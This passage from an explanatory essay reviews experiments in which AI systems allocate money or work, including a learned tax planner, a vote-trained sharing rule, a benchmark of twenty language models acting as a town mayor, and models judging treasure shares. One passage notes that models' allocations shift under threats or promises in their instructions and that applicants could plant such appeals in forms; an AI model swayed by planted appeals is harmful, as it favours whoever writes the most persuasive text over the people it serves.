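The evidence is thin, however. The participants were volunteers, only fifteen of them completed all the sessions, and there was no comparison group. One donor thought the program was fair partly because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a chance few people affected by public software will have. A better test would give some people a vote and others none, apply the same allocation to both groups, and ask those who did badly whether they accepted it.

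Openness about the procedure can also reduce trust. One volunteer cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and learned from the published models that the staff gave these factors little weight. She still thought the program was fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether other participants had put as much effort into their models as she had. *Komitee Equal Shares*, the Swiss arts committee's method, gives each member a receipt showing how their part of the budget was spent. Members can use the receipts to check the arithmetic, but the receipts also show who got their way.

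The defence is weakest for people who had no part in the procedure. A donor whose favourite pantry loses out can at least be told that his vote counted. A family whose pantry gets no bread that week was represented only by the pantry worker's vote, and nobody asked the family whether the worker should speak for them.

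## Experiments in which AI systems do the allocating

In a survey, people supply the judgements and a program applies them, but in some experiments an AI system works out its own rule for dividing money or assigns work itself. Researchers record what happens to the people or programs that receive the money or work. Such experiments might reveal good rules that nobody had thought of. They can also show what a language model does when its instructions leave the criterion vague, as the instructions for reviewing the veterans' contracts did.

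### Taxes learned by trial and error

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) simulated a small economy in which programs act as workers. These agents gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins, and the skilled ones earn more per house. Another program, the planner, sets the tax rate in each of seven income brackets, and every agent gets an equal share of the revenue. The agents and the planner learn by trial and error. An agent's score rises with money and falls with labour, so agents work less if taxes take too much of their earnings.

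The planner needs a score too, and for most of the work Zheng and colleagues chose equality multiplied by productivity. A revised version by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), also called *The AI Economist*, gives the formula as

score = (1 − G × N/(N − 1)) × total coins

where N is the number of agents and G is the Gini coefficient of their coins. For four agents, this works out as the sum of their coins with weights of 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, from the poorest to the richest. An extra coin for the richest agent therefore adds nothing unless some of it reaches the others through taxes or trade. The score also leaves out how hard anyone worked. One can defend both features, but few people would guess them from the words "equality" and "productivity".

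In the 2020 experiments, the learned tax schedule scored 16% higher than the next best system, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. That formula computes tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. Compared with no taxes, the learned schedule raised equality by 47% and cut productivity by 11%, which together raised the score by about 31%.

Part of the advantage over Saez's formula comes from trade. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, so prices fell and the poorest gatherers earned less. Agents also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. In an economy without these complications, the planner's tax schedule closely matched the formula's. This is good evidence that the method can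 find the best taxes for a given objective.

The 2021 paper also tests a second objective, which it calls utilitarian. This objective sums the agents' utilities after dividing each by the agent's money, so it isn't the utilitarian rule as economists usually define it. If one agent has a tenth of another's money, the paper's utility formula makes an extra coin worth about 1.7 times as much to the poorer agent. The weighting by money raises this ratio to about 17, if the weights are held fixed.

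Which conventional tax system did better depended on the objective. Saez's formula always scored higher than a version of the US federal tax schedule on the weighted sum of utilities, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents. The learned schedules for the two objectives were similar with four agents but differed with ten.

Zheng and colleagues then tested a learned tax schedule on people, who earned real money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The schedule had beaten Saez's formula by 16% among simulated workers on equality times productivity, the score the planner was trained on, but it only did about as well as the formula when people did the work. It did better than the formula on the weighted sum. In their 2021 paper, they say their results aren't ready for use as real policy.

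*TaxAgent* (2025) put a language model in the planner's role. It reports that the model's tax system produced the best social outcome of the four compared, which again included Saez's, with more equality and little loss of productivity. Whether that outcome is the best depends, as it did for the earlier planner, on how much productivity one would give up for equality.

### A rule trained to win votes

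Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, wanted to let the players' votes decide instead of choosing such a formula themselves. In their game, one of four players receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. All four decide how to split their coins between themselves and a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

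Three standard rules give quite different results. If the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and the others each put in all 4 of theirs, the fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

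Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. The libertarian rule removes that temptation but keeps the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player finishes the round with 8.9 coins but could have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiments, poorer players contributed more and more under this rule, but rich players did not.

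Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how real people had played and voted. They then trained a rule by trial and error to win as many votes as possible from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use for a final, paid set of rounds. The researchers used the results to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

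| Rival to the learned rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players who contributed less than about half of their coins got almost nothing back. When the starting amounts were most unequal, the learned rule won 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show which one players preferred.

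The human referees were 61 former players, who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they won. The payouts they chose depended less on players' contributions than the AI's did, and they gave too little to poorer players who contributed generously. Outperforming them is a respectable result because, despite their short training, they had a lifetime's experience of sharing with other people.

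Koster and colleagues write that the method relieves researchers of choosing an objective for each domain. They didn't have to decide how much weight to give equality, which is an advantage over a formula. But they chose majority voting as the objective, and an electorate in which the poorer players could outnumber the rich one by three to one. They acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective.

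The rule trained on self-interested simulated players came close to such a tyranny. When the starting amounts were unequal, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. Her ability to withhold coins protected her, but a patient waiting for treatment has nothing comparable to withhold, so a rule trained to win votes could neglect that patient without making the majority worse off.

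People in the game had played under both rules before they voted, a big advantage over most public consultation. Boston's families saw their children's new school hours only after the committee had voted. But the game took less than half an hour and paid at most £8, so voters had much less to lose than those families did. Koster and colleagues say their results don't support "AI government" and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt any such policy.

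### Twenty language models hand out the work

Unlike a planner trained for one game, a general-purpose language model has no explicit objective for allocation, so researchers have to infer its criterion from what it does. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

Each model plays the mayor of a small town with 12 members. The members are smaller language models with different abilities, and the mayor sees their scores on several standard tests at the start. In each of 63 cases, the mayor assigns 50 factual or mathematical questions one at a time. A member earns a commission for every question it receives, even if it answers wrongly, in which case the mayor can give the question to another member. After each attempt, the mayor sees the members' records, the overall return and the Gini coefficient.

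Shi and colleagues score the mayor by

score = (1 − Gini coefficient of questions per member) × return on investment

The return is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. The cost depends on the length of a member's answers and the speed of the model that writes them. For comparison, the researchers ran simple rules that need no language model. The fairness-first rule gives each question to the member who has received the fewest, and the efficiency-first rule picks from the members with the best return so far.

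| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model score) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2 (most equal model) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest model return) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest model score) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

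(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over the 63 cases.)

Both simple rules beat all 20 models, and choosing members at random beat 15 of them. Success in ordinary conversation didn't predict success at this task. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place in a popular ranking based on users' preferences, but came 13th and 19th here.

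### Whether the models are utilitarian

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian and accept severe inequality to get more done. The models did distribute work unequally, but the rest of their conclusion is doubtful.

If the models were trying to maximise the return, they did it badly, since the best of them achieved only 57% of the return of the efficiency-first rule. Many models seem to have relied too heavily on the initial test scores. For Grok 4, the number of questions a member received had a correlation of 0.88 with its initial scores but only 0.26 with its actual return. A manager who keeps giving work to people with impressive CVs, whatever they produce, also creates inequality, but that isn't utilitarianism. Shi and colleagues point out this bias in the models that rank highest for conversation.

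The return measures what the town gets for its money, not the members' welfare. Every assignment pays one commission, whoever gets it, and a wrong answer can lead to a second commission for somebody else. A utilitarian who counted commissions would therefore have no reason to favour the most capable members and might prefer mistakes. If extra commissions mattered less to members who already had many, the utilitarian would spread the work evenly. A model that pursues the return thus resembles a cost-conscious employer more than a utilitarian.

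The instructions told the models to allocate work "fairly and efficiently" without saying how to weigh the two. The test therefore shows how models interpret ambiguous instructions, which is useful because real instructions are often ambiguous. We can't tell from it what the models would do if nobody had mentioned fairness.

The researchers also limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a member. They report that shorter reasoning made the models less fair and more efficient, and summarise this as "think less, then more utilitarian". Inequality did rise for eight of the nine when they had to explain their choice in a single sentence. But the detailed results, whose column headings appear to be wrong, show that the return rose for only five models and fell for four. Hunyuan-TurboS did worse on both measures, with its Gini coefficient rising from 0.55 to 0.74 and its return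 falling from 69 to 47.

Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. For ten of the models, Shi and colleagues added promises of reward for equal distribution, threats of penalties for inequality, evidence about social norms, or a statement that fairness matters for its own sake. Promises raised the fairness measure by 0.08 on average and lowered the return by about 7 points. Threats raised fairness by the same amount and lowered the return by about 6 points. The evidence about norms and the statement about fairness each changed the fairness measure by 0.03 or less. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most strongly to threats, with fairness rising by 0.23 and the return falling by 18 points.

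Shi and colleagues present this as a vulnerability, but it could equally be a virtue, since an agency that asks for more equality presumably wants the model to provide it. The danger is that people outside the agency might influence the model in the same way. If job seekers could put threats or promises in their application forms, a model that responded to such appeals would favor whoever wrote the most persuasive form.

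In a few cases, there was no trade-off between fairness and return. When promised a reward, DeepSeek-V3-0324 improved on both. Its original allocation must therefore have been less fair and earned less than it could have, which suggests that better models or better instructions could achieve more of both.

The score is also contestable, because a 10% rise in the fairness measure raises it by as much as a 10% rise in the return. Squaring the fairness measure would give it more weight. On the average figures, the efficiency-first rule would then drop from above every model to about level with the lowest, and Kimi-K2 would narrowly overtake DeepSeek-V3-0324. The Gini coefficient also has an odd effect here, as it did when minimising it made everyone worse off. If the busiest member gets one more commission and nobody else loses anything, the score falls unless the return goes up.

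The benchmark still has some value. The fairness-first rule beat all 20 models on equality, and the efficiency-first rule beat them all on return. An agency that knows whether it wants equality or return can get more of it from a few lines of ordinary code than from any of the models, at least in this simulation. The tested models all date from 2025, and newer ones may match the rules.

### Judging one's own share

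Han and colleagues asked language models to judge allocations from a recipient's point of view, using the same questions that the 150 people had answered while imagining themselves as pirates. For each person, they ran each model once on that person's ten questions in the same order, which gave about 1,500 pairs of answers per model.

In one example, four pirates divide a treasure that is worth $236 to the pirate who answers. Her share is a trophy and a jacket, which she values at $73. This share is proportional, meaning that it is worth at least an equal fraction of the total to her, in this case a quarter, or $59. But another pirate might hold the stone bust, the diamond and the basketball, which the pirate who answers values at $99. The allocation would then fail a stricter test called envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers anyone else's share to their own.

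The models matched the answers of the people they were paired with 55% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. No model could have matched everyone, because people gave different answers to the same question. A fairer comparison is with the most common human answer to each question, which the models matched 60% to 82% of the time. A small model, Phi-4-14B, did best on both measures. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched 61% of individual answers and 68% of the most common ones. The models' answers agreed with people's most often when a share was very large or very small, and people mostly agreed with each other in those cases too.

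The models were generally stricter than people. Most of them accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did, but rejected many allocations that met only weaker standards of fairness. They also reacted differently to changes in the question. The table shows the percentage of shares that people and three of the models accepted, counting a refusal to swap as acceptance.

| | Saw only own share | Saw all shares | Asked if share was acceptable | Asked whether to swap |
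|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

(The first two columns cover a narrower set of allocations than the last two.)

Seeing the other pirates' shares made little difference to people but made GPT-5.6-Terra harder to satisfy. Asking about a swap made people much less content but made DeepSeek-R1 more content.

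Han and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of three models, using another language model to label the criterion behind each answer. When a model was shown only its own share, the criterion was usually whether that share held at least a quarter of the total value. When the question was whether to swap, the criterion was mostly a comparison of what the model would gain, unless the allocation was envy-free. An agency could therefore change a model's criterion by rewording the question, without anyone noticing. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, but the acceptance rates also changed with the question.

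A strict standard such as envy-freeness is often impossible to meet when items are indivisible. If two pirates both want the only diamond and there is nothing else to share, one of them will envy the other. A model that negotiates for somebody and holds out for an envy-free deal could turn down an offer that the person would gladly have taken.

People's answers aren't always a better guide than the models'. When a swap would have helped both pirates, people took it less than half the time, while every model took it more than 80% of the time. There seems to be little reason for a designer to train a model out of that. But a substantial number of people accepted swaps that made them worse off and helped another pirate, a generosity that most of the models lacked.

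Han and colleagues tried to bring two models closer to human judgement by fine-tuning them, or training them further, on the people's answers. Phi-4-14B improved on some questions, but mainly because it learned to give the most common answer whether or not the allocation was fair. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap questions fell by more than 40%. The researchers think the available data are too scarce for this kind of training, so a larger dataset might help. It would also have to preserve disagreement between people, because a model that always gives the majority's answer doesn't represent everyone else.

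These are judgements by a recipient, and a model that rejects $73 for itself might rate the same share as perfectly fair when allocating money to someone else. Other studies have made language models third-party planners, including those by Hosseini and Khanna (2025), who are two of Han's co-authors, by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), and by Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) on childhood lead testing. Planner studies are closer to what a public agency would ask a model to do.

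### Simulated recipients and real people

The 12 members of the simulated town don't react to how the mayor treats them, because Shi and colleagues recorded each member's answers to all the questions in advance and looked them up during the test. A member that gets no work for 40 rounds is just as capable in the 41st, and one that gets a lot of work doesn't improve with practice or become tired. Real workers lose skill when they get no work, improve with practice and get tired. An employer might therefore give a beginner some of the work now to have two good workers next year, which the benchmark counts purely as a loss of efficiency.

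The members also have no use for their commissions. Equal shares are a natural standard when nothing distinguishes the recipients' needs, but job seekers' needs differ because of debts, children and illnesses. Han and colleagues note that their criteria ignore need, merit and past disadvantage. People's answers to Yaari and Bar-Hillel's fruit problem depended on whether the two men differed in their needs or their tastes. A model's answers about dividing treasure are therefore weak evidence of how it would divide something people need, such as insulin.

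The workers in the simulated economy respond to taxes, and learn to avoid some of them, but only to maximize the utility formula the researchers gave them. They can't resent a tax, vote against it or move abroad. They also don't ask the program's author how to get a better result, which the veterans' contractors did. An allocator that performs well in a simulation may do much worse once real recipients have read its instructions.

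Simulations are still a cheap and harmless way to reject bad rules and find promising ones. Koster and colleagues trained their system on simulated players because live games with people would have taken too long and cost too much, and the rule they found did win votes from real people. Training on imitations of people produced a more popular rule than training on perfectly self-interested players, except when everyone started with the same number of coins, where the two rules did about equally well.

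Testing a language model's allocations on real people would require a trial like the Swiss refugee trial. An employment agency could randomly assign some cases to advisers who see the model's recommendation and others to advisers who don't, then follow both groups for several years. The agency should record wages, job quality and results for the worst-off, as well as the number of placements. People with different criteria could then judge the model by the outcomes they care about, and some might change their minds about using it.
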